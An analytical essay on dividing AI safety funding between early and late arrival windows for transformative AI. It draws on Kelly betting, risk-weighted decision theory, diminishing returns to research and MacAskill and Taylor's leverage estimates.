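Divide the possible arrival dates into windows, numbered i = 1 to n. Let p_i be the probability that transformative AI arrives in window i, with a final window for very late arrival or none, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The funder spends x_i on work that helps if AI arrives in window i, and s_i(x_i) is the probability that civilisation survives in that case. The overall chance of survival is

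S = p_1 s_1(x_1) + p_2 s_2(x_2) + … + p_n s_n(x_n).

The chance of catastrophe is the sum of the terms p_i(1 − s_i(x_i)), which equals 1 − S because the p_i add up to 1. Any division of the budget that minimizes the chance of catastrophe therefore maximizes S.

If survival has a value of 1 and catastrophe a value of 0, the expected value is 1 × S + 0 × (1 − S), which equals S. So a funder who minimises the chance of ruin will divide the money the same way as one who maximises expected value. This holds however fast the survival chances rise with spending, and even if they don't rise at all.

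How bad a catastrophe would be doesn't affect the best division of work between early and late windows. If survival is worth a and catastrophe is worth some lower number b, expected value is b + (a − b)S, which rises with the probability of survival, S. The division that maximizes S is therefore best whether b is minus one million or minus one trillion. The size of b does matter when deciding how much to spend on AI safety instead of on malaria or education.

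Suppose there is a 40% chance of early arrival and a 60% chance of late arrival (these numbers are invented), and the funder can choose among three plans.

| Plan | Survival if early | Survival if late | Overall survival | Catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything on early arrival | 82% | 80% | 80.8% | 19.2% |
| Mostly early | 80% | 85% | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| Mostly late | 74% | 90% | 83.6% | 16.4% |

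"Mostly late" is best by both rules. Some people will still prefer "mostly early", because its chance of catastrophe is never above 20%, whereas "mostly late" leaves a 26% chance if AI comes early. That preference may be sensible for someone who doesn't trust the 40% figure. But if the figure is right, "mostly early" makes ruin more likely, so the preference can't be justified as ruin avoidance.

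The two rules can favour different choices when surviving futures differ in value. If a future that survives late arrival were worth half as much as one that survives early arrival, "mostly early" would score 0.32 + 0.255 = 0.575 and "mostly late" would score 0.296 + 0.27 = 0.566. A funder who maximises expected value would then choose "mostly early" and accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe. The rules can also disagree when something besides survival matters, such as the lives people lead before transformative AI arrives or the money a donor has left for other causes.

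Losses of money and standing fit into the same calculation. They matter to civilisation because a field that is broke or discredited can do less to help it survive later. Suppose a loud public campaign about 2027 would raise the chance of survival by 5 percentage points if AI arrives early, but would damage the field's credibility enough to lower that chance by 3 points if AI arrives late. At a 40% chance of early arrival, the campaign adds 0.4 × 5 = 2 points and subtracts 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so it is barely worth doing. At a 35% chance, it would do more harm than good. The possible loss of standing can therefore outweigh the campaign's benefit, but the funder has no reason to rule out the campaign regardless of the odds.

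### The double-or-nothing Earth

The case for giving ruin extra weight is strongest when success can multiply what is at stake. The economist Tyler Cowen described such a gamble to Bankman-Fried in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded in January 2022, ten months before FTX collapsed. The game has a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play it, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

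Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, so a person who counts each Earth at full value and cares only about the average should play. But the players have to win all ten rounds to have anything left, and the chance of that is 0.51 to the tenth power, or 1 in 840. They would then have 1,024 Earths, so the whole 22% gain in expected value comes from an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

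Bankman-Fried never plainly said yes. He had just said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He then asked to assume that the two Earths would be in universes that couldn't affect each other, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. When Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would lead to nonexistence, he answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence". Most readers have taken this as acceptance, and it is hard to read as a refusal.

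His caveat matters because the odds in Cowen's game are so close to even that a small doubt about the value of a second Earth is enough to justify refusing. If the second Earth is worth a fraction v of the first, one round has an expected value of 0.51 × (1 + v), which exceeds 1 only if v is above about 0.96. Anyone who thinks a duplicate planet adds even 5% less than the original should therefore refuse, even with no aversion to risk. Someone who values only survival, and gives the second Earth no weight, should refuse at any odds short of certainty. With a 90% chance of winning each round, the expected number of Earths after ten rounds is about 357, while the chance that anything survives is 35%. Many people would still refuse, and a small doubt about v could not be their reason.

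A Kelly bettor with a 51% chance of winning an even-money bet would stake 2% of the bankroll. Nobody can stake 2% of the Earth in this game. Even if they could, the typical gain after ten rounds would be about 0.2%, so a bettor following the Kelly rule would give up nearly all of the 22% expected gain in exchange for safety.

The interview came up again in court. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, quotes a live report from Bankman-Fried's sentencing, in which Judge Lewis Kaplan called him a man willing to flip a coin over the continued existence of life on earth and said that the customer funds Bankman-Fried's trading firm had spent "were not his to use". An appeals court upheld the fraud conviction and the 25-year sentence in June 2026, as McGreevy reported in *Convicted crypto fraudster seeking Trump pardon loses bid to overturn 25 year*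 (2026). His attitude to risk may well have made the collapse more likely. But he was convicted for taking other people's money, and he would still have been guilty if he had staked only a prudent 2% of it, as a Kelly bettor might.

### Forbidding any risk of ruin

One response to the doubling game is to rule out such bets altogether. *The Precautionary Principle* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) defends a rule of this kind. It separates harm that stays local from harm that can spread through a whole system and destroy it. Local harm can be weighed against benefits in the usual way. But the paper argues that nobody should take an action that could cause irreversible global harm without near-certainty that it is safe, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want to go ahead. The paper puts genetically modified crops in this category.

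Their main argument is that repeated risks accumulate. A society that accepts a 1% chance of destruction every year has a 37% chance of lasting a century and less than a 1% chance of lasting five centuries. Each year's gamble can look worthwhile on its own even though the series is almost sure to end in ruin. This is right, and it is a good reason to count the later risks that a decision leads to. But the argument requires the risk to recur at a similar size. If the 1% halved every year, the total chance of destruction over all time would be only about 2%. The arrival of transformative AI might bring a single dangerous period or begin a permanent danger, and the argument is much stronger in the second case.

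However, the ban fails as a guide to dividing safety money even if the danger is permanent. All three plans in the table above carry some risk of catastrophe (16.4%, 17% and 19.2%), and so does doing nothing. A rule that forbids every option with a chance of ruin therefore leaves the funder with nothing to choose. Treating ruin as infinitely bad doesn't help, because a 16% chance of an infinite loss and a 19% chance of one both have an infinite expected loss. The logarithm that underlies the Kelly rule has the same problem if catastrophe counts as zero wealth. Bankman-Fried made a related point to Cowen, that the mathematics of expected value works nicely only while all the numbers are finite.

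The rule could instead be to choose the option with the smallest chance of ruin. This would rank the plans, but in the same order as expected survival, as the proof above shows. A limit on the chance of ruin, such as "no more than 18%", would exclude the first plan, but the funder would need another criterion to choose between the others.

The writer Scott Alexander applied the idea to AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization*, a 2023 essay on his blog. He was answering the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had compared opposition to AI with the opposition that held back nuclear power. Alexander agreed that people had been far too cautious about nuclear power and about building homes. He argued that inventing things has been a very good bet overall, and that a society should keep making it even though some inventions turn out badly. But he added that a sensible gambler never stakes everything,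 however favourable the bet, and that a society does so when it develops a technology able to destroy the world.

Alexander's argument works best against people who infer from past technologies that AI must be worth the risk. Those technologies were bets we could lose without destroying the world, so winning most of them is little evidence about a bet that could destroy it. The argument is weaker as a general prohibition. Developers can build AI in stages and stop between them, and a stage too weak to destroy the world puts only part of what we have at stake. Halting technological progress also carries risks, from pandemics and nuclear war, that better technology might reduce. And if utility is logarithmic and falls to minus infinity at extinction, a society would have to refuse a technology with a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction, which Alexander presumably wouldn't want.

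Alexander's question also differs from the funder's. A company or a government can decide whether to build a dangerous system, but a foundation that pays for safety research usually can't, and must decide how to respond to a bet that others are already making. Alexander's reasoning gives that foundation a reason to support slower development, if it can find a way, but has no bearing on how much to set aside for 2028 and how much for 2040.

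### Averages over time

Ergodicity economics offers a more technical reason to distrust expected value. A process is ergodic if the average over many parallel copies at one moment equals the average for a single copy over a long time. The physicist Ole Peters (2019) argued in *The ergodicity problem in economics* that growing wealth is usually not ergodic and that economists have used the wrong average. One example is the stock that gains 5% a day on average yet ruins almost anyone who keeps all their money in it. Peters thinks people should maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time, since each person lives only one life.

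Economists were mostly unpersuaded. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, replied that expected utility theory doesn't assume ergodicity and that economists stopped treating expected money as the goal centuries ago, when Bernoulli proposed logarithmic utility. Toda (2023) went further and called the approach pseudoscience in the paper's title, because it had produced no falsifiable implications. That is a little harsh, since Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021) found in a Copenhagen experiment that people chose gambles more cautiously when gains and losses multiplied their wealth than when they added to it, roughly as the theory predicts. But how a few people behave with small sums doesn't settle how anyone ought to choose, and Samuelson is still right to object that someone who prefers a different trade-off between growth and risk isn't making a mistake.

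The approach adds little when the risk is a catastrophe. Humanity may go through the arrival of transformative AI only once, and a single event has no long-run average. If the danger does recur, any plan with a fixed chance of extinction in each period has a long-run growth rate of minus infinity, so all such plans are tied again. Peters's complaint about averaging over imaginary copies also loses its force when the only outcomes are survival and catastrophe. An expected value of 0.83 is then the probability that the one real civilisation survives, which is what someone who fears ruin wants to know.

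### Risk-averse decision theories

The philosopher Lara Buchak gives the most careful defence of giving bad outcomes extra weight. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she argues that a rational person can care about how outcomes are spread as well as their average value. Her formula starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the gain from each step up to the next better outcome, multiplied by r(q), where q is the probability of doing at least that well and the function r reflects the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the result is ordinary expected value. If r(q) = q², a 50% chance of an improvement adds only a quarter of that improvement's value.

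Someone with that second attitude would turn down Cowen's game, because one round is worth 0.51² × 2 = 0.52 Earths to them and not playing is worth 1. They would play if the chance of winning were above about 71%, so the theory allows strong caution without forbidding every risk.

When the funder's problem has only two outcomes, the formula gives r(S). Since r rises with S, the plan with the highest chance of survival still comes first. However risk-averse a funder is in Buchak's sense, it will divide the money between early and late arrival exactly as a risk-neutral funder would. Risk aversion can still be a good reason to split a donation among several charities, as Buchak (2023) showed in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*. In her cases, the good done by one charity adds to the good done by another, so splitting makes a very bad total less likely. Survival doesn't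 add up this way, because AI arrives in one window, civilisation either survives or doesn't, and money spent on the other windows can't make up for a catastrophe.

Risk aversion starts to matter once there are at least three outcomes. Suppose catastrophe is worth 0, a mediocre future 50 and a flourishing one 100, with probabilities of 20%, 40% and 40%. One project would move 5 percentage points of probability from catastrophe to the mediocre future, and another would move 6 points from the mediocre future to the flourishing one.

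| | Expected value | Value with r(q) = q² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No project | 60 | 40 |
| Prevent some catastrophes | 62.5 | 44.1 |
| Improve some surviving futures | 63 | 42.6 |

A risk-neutral funder would choose to improve surviving futures, while the risk-averse one would choose to prevent catastrophes. People who say that ruin deserves more weight than its expected loss usually have this kind of risk aversion in mind, and Buchak's theory makes it a coherent view. However, the theory gives up one of the axioms of expected utility, so a person who follows it can make a plan and later want to abandon it without having learned anything unexpected.

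Extra weight on the worst outcome also doesn't always favour survival. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do now. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2024), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew argued that if they judge risks with a theory like Buchak's, they may have to prefer an earlier extinction, because a long future might contain enormous suffering, which would be worse than no future. Suppose survival leads to a flourishing future worth 100 with a probability of 70% and to a miserable one worth −100 with a probability of 30%. The expected value of survival is 40, compared with 0 for extinction. With r(q) = q², its risk-weighted value is −100 + 0.49 × 200 = −2, slightly below extinction.

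Pettigrew expected many readers to treat this as a reason to reject one of the longtermists' premises, and he didn't say which conclusion was right. The 30% in the example is an assumption, and lowering it to 20% puts survival ahead again, at 28. But anyone who wants to give ruin extra weight first has to say which outcome is worst, and it may not be extinction.

A risk-averse funder dividing money between short and long timelines would need to know how the outcomes differ between arrival windows. If early arrival mainly threatened permanent catastrophe, and late arrival mainly threatened a poor but survivable future, risk aversion would move money towards work on early arrival. If late arrival were more likely to bring lasting misery, for example because governments had used the extra years to build tools of oppression, risk aversion could move money towards work on late arrival.

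## Dividing one budget among possible arrival dates

Any rule for dividing a budget between early and late arrival has to turn probabilities into amounts of money. Bettors at a racetrack face a version of this problem. They place every stake before the start, one horse wins, and they lose the money they put on the others. A safety funder likewise pays for work before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive. The AI then arrives in one window, and work that helps only in the other windows is wasted. Kelly's original paper covered races of this kind, and later work derived how more and less cautious gamblers would bet. The resulting formulas give a split of the budget for each attitude to ruin.

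### Kelly's split

Suppose horse i wins with probability p_i and returns o_i dollars for each dollar staked on it. The gambler bets the whole bankroll and puts a share b_i on each horse. If horse i wins, the bankroll becomes o_i b_i times its old size. A Kelly bettor therefore maximises

p_1 log(o_1 b_1) + p_2 log(o_2 b_2) + … + p_n log(o_n b_n).

Each term is the sum of p_i log o_i, which the gambler can't influence, and p_i log b_i, which depends on the stake. A little more money on horse i adds value at the rate p_i/b_i. At the best split this rate is the same for every horse, since otherwise the gambler could gain by moving money from one to another. The shares are then proportional to the probabilities, and as both add up to 1,

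b_i = p_i.

The odds don't affect how the Kelly bettor divides the money. Ferguson and Gilstein (1985), in *Optimal Investment Policies for the Horse Race Model*, give an example of how strange this can look. Three horses have winning chances of 10%, 30% and 60% and return $100, $10 and $1.50 per dollar. The Kelly bettor puts 60% of the money on the third horse, although that bet loses money on average and leaves the bettor with only 90% of the original fortune when the horse wins. If the bookmaker raises the payout on the first horse from $100 to $1,000, the bettor doesn't increase the stake. Multiplying the payout by ten adds log 10 to the logarithm of wealth if that horse wins, whether the stake was large or small, so it gives no reason to change the stake.

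For the funder, p_i is the chance that transformative AI arrives in window i, b_i is the share of the budget spent on work for that window, and o_i is productivity, the preparedness that each unit of spending buys. In an invented example, early, middle and late windows have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Their leverage, meaning how much good a unit of effort does if AI arrives then, is 3, 2 and 1. If the differences in leverage come entirely from productivity, Kelly's split is 30/40/30, and it would be the same if early work were a hundred times as productive as late work.

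Kelly's theorems about long-run growth can't justify this split, because AI arrives only once. In *Multivariate Rényi divergences characterise betting games with multiple lotteries*, Ducuara, Haapasalo and Takakura (2026) place Kelly's race within expected utility theory, as a game for a risk-averse player. On that reading, the split is justified only if the funder values preparedness logarithmically.

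Kelly's split tolerates moderate mistakes in the forecast. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) gives a formula with a separate term for the loss from betting b when the true probabilities are p, the sum of p_i log(p_i/b_i). If the funder divides the money 50/30/20 to match its forecast, but the true probabilities are 30/40/30, the loss is 0.083, equivalent to wasting 8% of the budget. But if the funder gives nothing to a possible window, the loss is infinite.

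### More cautious and less cautious gamblers

Now let the funder have relative risk aversion γ, measured over preparedness instead of wealth. An extra dollar for window i adds value at the rate p_i o_i^(1−γ) b_i^(−γ). Setting these rates equal gives

b_i proportional to p_i^(1/γ) × o_i^((1−γ)/γ).

Bleuler and colleagues derive the same formula in different notation. When γ = 1, the exponent on the odds is zero and the formula reduces to Kelly's split.

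With γ = 2, roughly equivalent to half Kelly in ordinary betting, each share is proportional to the square root of p_i/o_i. In the three-window example those roots are 0.316, 0.447 and 0.548, so the split is about 24/34/42. This more cautious funder spends most on the late window, where a dollar achieves least. Under Kelly's split, preparedness is 0.9 if AI arrives early, 0.8 in the middle window and 0.3 if it arrives late. A funder with γ = 2 gives up some early preparedness to raise that 0.3 to about 0.42.

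As γ grows without limit, the shares become proportional to 1/o_i, and preparedness becomes equal in every window. In the example, the split is 18/27/55, and preparedness is about 0.55 whenever AI arrives. Bleuler and colleagues describe the equivalent bet as completely risk-free, because it pays the same whichever horse wins. This split ignores the probabilities, so a window with a 1% chance would get as much money as one with a 60% chance if work for them were equally productive. Average preparedness, weighted by probability, drops from 0.68 under Kelly to 0.62 at γ = 2 and 0.55 in this limit.

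Lower risk aversion has the opposite effect. At γ = 1/2 the split is 40/47/13, and as γ approaches zero all the money goes to the window with the largest p_i o_i.

The simplest form of fractional Kelly makes little sense for this budget. A half-Kelly gambler would halve every bet and keep half the bankroll in cash, which remains if the bets lose. A funder who did the same would spend 15%, 20% and 15% of the budget on the three windows and save the other half. Unless the saved money can do some good later, this only halves preparedness in every window, including the worst one.

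### The split with the highest expected value

Suppose v_i is the leverage in window i. If returns are linear, so that the tenth million achieves as much as the first, the expected value of a split is the sum of p_i v_i b_i, and the best split gives the whole budget to the window with the largest p_i v_i. In the example the products are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, so the best split is 100/0/0.

People who object to expected value because they worry about ruin are objecting to this plan. It is also very sensitive to the forecast. The forecasts of autumn 2026 moved by more than 4 percentage points. If just 4 points of probability move from the early window to the middle one, the first two products become 0.78 and 0.88, and the whole budget goes to the middle window.

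But returns to research are almost certainly not linear. Suppose work in window i achieves v_i times the logarithm of the effort spent there. The funder then maximises the sum of p_i v_i log b_i. A further dollar in window i is worth p_i v_i/b_i, and the best split makes this value equal across windows, so each window's share is proportional to p_i v_i. The split is 45/40/15. If the forecast moves by the same 4 points, the split becomes 40/45/15, so only 5% of the budget moves from the first window to the second.

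Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued informally for diversifying because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like. Teams should therefore work under different assumptions, and an approach is worth including if it helps cover the reasonable ones. Diminishing returns also favor diversifying, and they indicate how much of the budget each option should get.

Returns can diminish faster or more slowly than a logarithm. Let the curvature η measure how fast they diminish, with the value of a further dollar proportional to 1/(effort)^η. Linear returns have η = 0 and logarithmic returns have η = 1. The best shares are proportional to (p_i v_i)^(1/η). The split in the example is 53/42/6 with η = 1/2 and 40/37/23 with η = 2.

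The mathematics is the same as for the cautious gambler, but the two exponents mean different things. The funder can choose γ, which expresses how much risk to accept, but has to estimate the curvature η, which describes how research works.

This difference matters when civilisation is what might be lost. Suppose each doubling of effort adds 3 percentage points to the chance of survival if AI arrives early, 2 if it arrives in the middle window and 1 if it arrives late. The split with the smallest chance of catastrophe is then 45/40/15. Kelly's rule is designed to protect a bankroll from ruin, but its 30/40/30 split slightly raises the chance of catastrophe, the ruin the funder cares about most, by about 0.23 percentage points.

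### Productivity or stakes

The two logarithmic formulas treat leverage differently because leverage can enter as either productivity or stakes. Productivity is how much preparedness each dollar produces. Early work could produce more because researchers can test their tools on models much like the ones that will matter. Stakes are how much an added unit of preparedness is worth, which is little in a window where civilisation would almost certainly survive anyway. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* similarly recommends tracking both the gains readers can make and the default chance of avoiding an AI takeover, since both vary with timelines.

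Let a_i be productivity and w_i the stakes. With curvature η the best shares are proportional to

(p_i w_i)^(1/η) × a_i^((1−η)/η).

At η = 1, productivity has an exponent of zero and cancels. It multiplies effort inside the logarithm, so it only adds a constant. The stakes still affect the division because they multiply the whole logarithm. Kelly's rule is the case in which returns are logarithmic and the stakes are equal in every window.

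The table gives the budget split for the three-window example, first with the leverage of 3, 2 and 1 treated entirely as productivity, then with it treated entirely as stakes. Each split lists the rounded percentages for the early, middle and late windows, in that order.

| Curvature | Leverage as productivity | Leverage as stakes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (linear) | 100/0/0 | 100/0/0 |
| 1/2 | 40/47/13 | 53/42/6 |
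| 1 (logarithmic) | 30/40/30 | 45/40/15 |
| 2 | 24/34/42 | 40/37/23 |
| Very large | 18/27/55 | 33/33/33 |

With a curvature of 2, the late window gets the most money if "leverage" means productivity and the least if it means stakes. A funder who has only heard that early work is "three times as high-leverage" therefore doesn't know enough to divide a budget. When returns diminish faster than logarithmically, high productivity is a reason to spend less on a window, because a modest sum already achieves most of what is worth achieving there.

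Even in the logarithmic case, productivity cancels out only if there would be no preparedness without the funder's money. Ferguson and Gilstein also study a race in which the gambler keeps the original fortune whatever happens and adds any winnings to it, and there the odds do affect the stakes. Suppose civilisation already has 1 unit of preparedness in every window, which is as much as the funder's whole budget could buy in the late window. Maximising the expected logarithm of total preparedness then gives a split of about 45/55/0. With ten times the budget, the split would be 32/42/26, much closer to the probabilities. Productivity therefore matters a good deal when the funder's budget is small compared with existing preparedness.

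For this reason, Owen Cotton-Barratt included productivity when he compared early and late AI safety work in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). He considered the value of adding one unit of work to a fixed total. With logarithmic returns, that value is proportional to p × n / r, where p is the chance of facing the problem, n is how relevant today's work will turn out to be, and r is the total work done on the problem by the time people need a solution. Fewer people will have worked on early scenarios by the time they arrive, so r is smaller and an extra unit counts for more. He favoured a portfolio of separate efforts for early and late AI over a single strategy meant to handle both.

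### Work that helps in every window

Work that is useful whenever AI arrives, such as independent measurement, corresponds to cash at the racetrack, which keeps its value whichever horse wins. Long (2026), in *Single-Event Multinomial Full Kelly via Implicit State Positions*, works out how much cash to hold by using the fact that a dollar of cash is equivalent to a small bet on every horse.

Suppose a dollar of all-window work buys, in each window, a fraction e of the preparedness that a dollar of work targeted at that window would buy. With n windows, getting the same preparedness from targeted work would cost n × e dollars. If n × e is more than 1, all-window work is the cheaper way to prepare for all the windows.

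With logarithmic returns, a funder who can choose only targeted work puts some money into every window. Suppose all-window work becomes available and is e times as effective as targeted work in each of n windows. If e exceeds 1/n, the funder can swap some targeted work for all-window work, keep preparedness unchanged in every window and have money left over. With three windows, all-window work is therefore worth funding once it is more than a third as effective in each as targeted work. If its effectiveness varies between windows, the fractions have to add up to more than 1. The same test applies to betting on a race, where cash corresponds to all-window work. Bleuler and colleagues prove that a bettor has no need to hold cash unless the reciprocals of the odds add up to more than 1, which means that the bookmaker has a built-in margin.

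The budget switches to all-window work abruptly, and at a lower value of e than many people would guess. Long's formula gives window i a targeted share of p_i − c × e, or nothing if that is negative, where c is the share for all-window work. In the three-window example with Kelly's rule, c is zero while e is below one third. Just above one third, c jumps to 90%, and the other 10% goes to the middle window, which is the most probable. From e = 0.4 upwards, all-window work gets the whole budget. Similarly, in Ferguson and Gilstein's four-horse example, the reciprocals of the odds add up to only 1.06, but the Kelly bettor already keeps 82% of the money in cash.

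Unequal stakes make the switch to all-window work more gradual. If the targeted split would be 45/40/15 and e is 0.4, all-window work gets 75% of the budget, targeted work for the early window gets 15%, and targeted work for the middle window gets 10%. With linear returns, the threshold for e is 45% instead of a third, because all-window work then has to achieve more than spending the whole budget on targeted work for the early window.

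Funders should not take a jump from nothing to 90% literally, because the model assumes that each dollar of all-window work replaces the same amount of targeted work, however much is spent. In reality, returns to all-window work also diminish as the best measurement projects run out. If the model treated all-window work as a separate kind of effort with its own logarithmic returns, the first dollars spent on it would be so valuable that it would always get a share of the budget.

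The threshold also depends on how the funder draws the windows. Cutting the late window in two lowers the threshold from one third to one quarter, although nothing in the world has changed. At γ = 2, with leverage as productivity, the same cut raises the late share from 42% to about 50%. The logarithmic splits don't change, because probabilities add up when windows merge, which is an advantage of the logarithm. A sensible window is a period that needs different work from its neighbours. Even with windows drawn this way, the racetrack comparison isn't exact, because a bet on a losing horse is worth nothing, while some early work is still useful later.

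### How quickly returns to research diminish

Cotton-Barratt's argument for logarithmic returns starts from ignorance. Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* imagines a problem that people solve completely once they have spent some amount D on it and not at all before. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range should have more than a 30% chance of containing it. The probability of D then spreads fairly evenly over a logarithmic scale, from a lowest plausible cost x to a highest plausible cost y. The chance of having solved the problem after spending z is

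log(z/x) / log(y/x).

Every doubling of spending, z, adds the same amount to the probability of solving the problem. If the plausible cost runs from $1 million to $10 billion, each doubling adds about 7.5 percentage points, whether from $10 million to $20 million or from $1 billion to $2 billion. The curve describes the funder's uncertainty, since any single problem is either solved or unsolved.

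Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to whole fields. Suppose a field has many problems whose difficulties are spread over several factors of ten, and harder problems are no more valuable on average than easy ones. Researchers who solve the easiest first will find about as many problems that cost $1 million to $10 million as problems that cost $10 million to $100 million. The second group takes ten times the money and yields about the same benefit, so returns are again logarithmic. Starting with the problems that have the best ratio of benefit to cost gives a similar curve.

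Returns diminish more slowly when people work on every problem in parallel. In one of his examples, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling total effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units cuts the value of a further unit by a factor of 1.4. Logarithmic returns would cut it by a factor of 2. He doubts this matters much in practice, because it happens only as the field runs out of problems, and real research tends to open new ones.

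The argument is quite persuasive for open-ended research and makes fewer assumptions than most models, but it fits AI safety less well. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to break down near the beginning and end of a field, and much of AI safety is young. He also assumes that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest, and people who hope for one decisive solution to alignment would disagree. The argument leaves out predictable, repetitive work. Most testing of new models before release is of this kind, and a funder can estimate its cost fairly well. If a safety measure is useless until it is nearly complete, its returns have a threshold and don't follow a smooth curve.

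Data from other fields show strong diminishing returns, though they don't show that returns are specifically logarithmic. *The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) cites drug approvals, industrial experience curves and historical research progress, among other evidence. Scannell, in work published by the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted billion dollars of research fell roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Under logarithmic returns, output per dollar is inversely proportional to total spending so far, so total spending would have had to rise about a hundredfold to produce this decline. The decline stopped around 2010, partly because companies turned to rare diseases. Each new drug now has fewer eligible patients, so a count of approvals exaggerates the recovery.

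The measured returns to computer chip research depend on the unit of output. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling a chip's power now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so returns per doubling have diminished sharply. But Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018) notes that the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year. Forty years of such growth multiplies that number by about 160,000, which far exceeds the growth in researchers. Whether chip research has diminishing returns therefore depends on whether people value doublings or transistors.

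For AI safety, the natural unit is the chance of survival, but even then the curve could take several shapes. If each doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points, returns are logarithmic. If each doubling halves the remaining chance of catastrophe, the value of a further dollar is inversely proportional to the square of effort, which is a curvature of 2. Returns can't stay logarithmic indefinitely, because the chance of survival can't exceed 100%.

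Economists who study science often use a different curve. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) models a scientist's output as funding raised to a power below 1, so returns diminish more slowly than they would with a logarithm. In one of its simulations, total funding rises by 85% and total output by 160%, even though each scientist has diminishing returns to money, presumably because scientists with more guaranteed funding spend less time applying for grants. Returns to a whole field can therefore differ from returns to individual scientists.

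*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives two reasons for diminishing returns: crowding, and ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. With crowding, the pace of progress rises with the number of people working at once to the power 3/4, so twice as many researchers make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Crowding alone implies a curvature of 1/4, which would make the expected-value split in the three-window example, with leverage as stakes, 61/38/1. The paper represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas with an exponent of 2.4. When both effects apply, multiplying research effort by a constant factor eventually raises the level of technology by that factor to the power 0.75/2.4, or about 0.31. This gives a curvature of 0.69 and a split of 49/41/10, fairly close to the logarithmic 45/40/15.

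These exponents describe technology in the economy as a whole. The paper acknowledges that economists struggle to distinguish crowding from the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, since both make researchers look less productive. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, warns that poor data and closely correlated inputs and outputs can make such estimates unreliable. Crowding may also have other causes. In the mathematical model of *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026), returns diminish as a community grows because its members must spend more time catching up with one another's discoveries. An urgent expansion of early-window work could have this problem even if plenty of easy projects remained.

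There seems to be no comparable measurement for AI safety. Models of safety spending assume a curve, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* lists as a critical limitation that its diminishing returns stay constant over time. Cotton-Barratt warned that his own comparison depended heavily on the logarithm. In the median guesses he collected from colleagues in 2015, AI was 0.22 times as likely within twenty years as in the following fifty, current work on the early problem was 1.5 times as relevant as current work on the late one, and the late problem would receive ten times as much total work. With logarithmic returns, a unit of early work was therworth 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or 3.3 times as much as a unit of late work. These guesses are now only of historical interest, but with a curvature of 1/2 the last factor would have been the square root of 10, making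 the two kinds of work about equally valuable, while with a curvature of 2 early work would have been worth 33 times as much.

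## Where effort achieves most: estimates for early and late arrival

Dividing work by expected value requires estimates of each arrival window's probability and leverage. Forecasters revise their probabilities every few months, but hardly anyone has published estimates of leverage. The most detailed recent attempt is *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, January 2026), a rough note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor. They wrote it to question a common view in AI safety, that effort counts most if AI arrives very soon because few people are preparing for that case and an AI takeover is more likely in it.

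### Three dates and two kinds of impact

MacAskill and Taylor consider AI that does all AI research and development by itself arriving at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. If it arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies very probably builds it, in a world much like the present one. The AI safety community is fairly rich from its investments in AI companies, but it can't usefully spend most of the money in time. By 2035, governments and businesses have had years to get used to AI, and China may have taken the lead. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead. The safety community has had twenty more years to learn, but probably has less influence over whoever is building AI. MacAskill and Taylor also expect AI to improve more slowly after a late arrival, which would give institutions longer to react.

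Effort can help by making an AI takeover less likely or by improving the future if humans keep control, for example by preventing a coup carried out with AI. The value of work against takeover is the reduction in risk (its productivity) multiplied by the value of the future if no takeover happens (its stakes). The value of work to improve the future is the improvement multiplied by the chance of avoiding a takeover. The usual case for focusing on short timelines is based only on the reduction in takeover risk.

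Both authors therefore estimated the value of the future for each date. They assumed that almost all of that value depends on reaching a nearly ideal outcome, and that four kinds of failure would rule that out. Each probability in the table is conditional on AI not having taken over and on civilisation having avoided the failures in the rows above. The figures are for 2027, 2035 and 2045, in that order.

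| | Taylor | MacAskill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76/80/75% | 80.1/86.5/80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes, such as war or a pandemic | 97/96/95% | 98.5/97/95.5% |
| Giving power to enough people with good values | 57/65/55% | 16/19.5/13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection and of bargaining between values | 50/55/40% | 34.5/41.6/40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21/0.27/0.14 | 0.044/0.068/0.043 |

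The last row is roughly the product of the other four. (Taylor's figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, so her 0.14 looks like a slip, but 2045 still comes last.)

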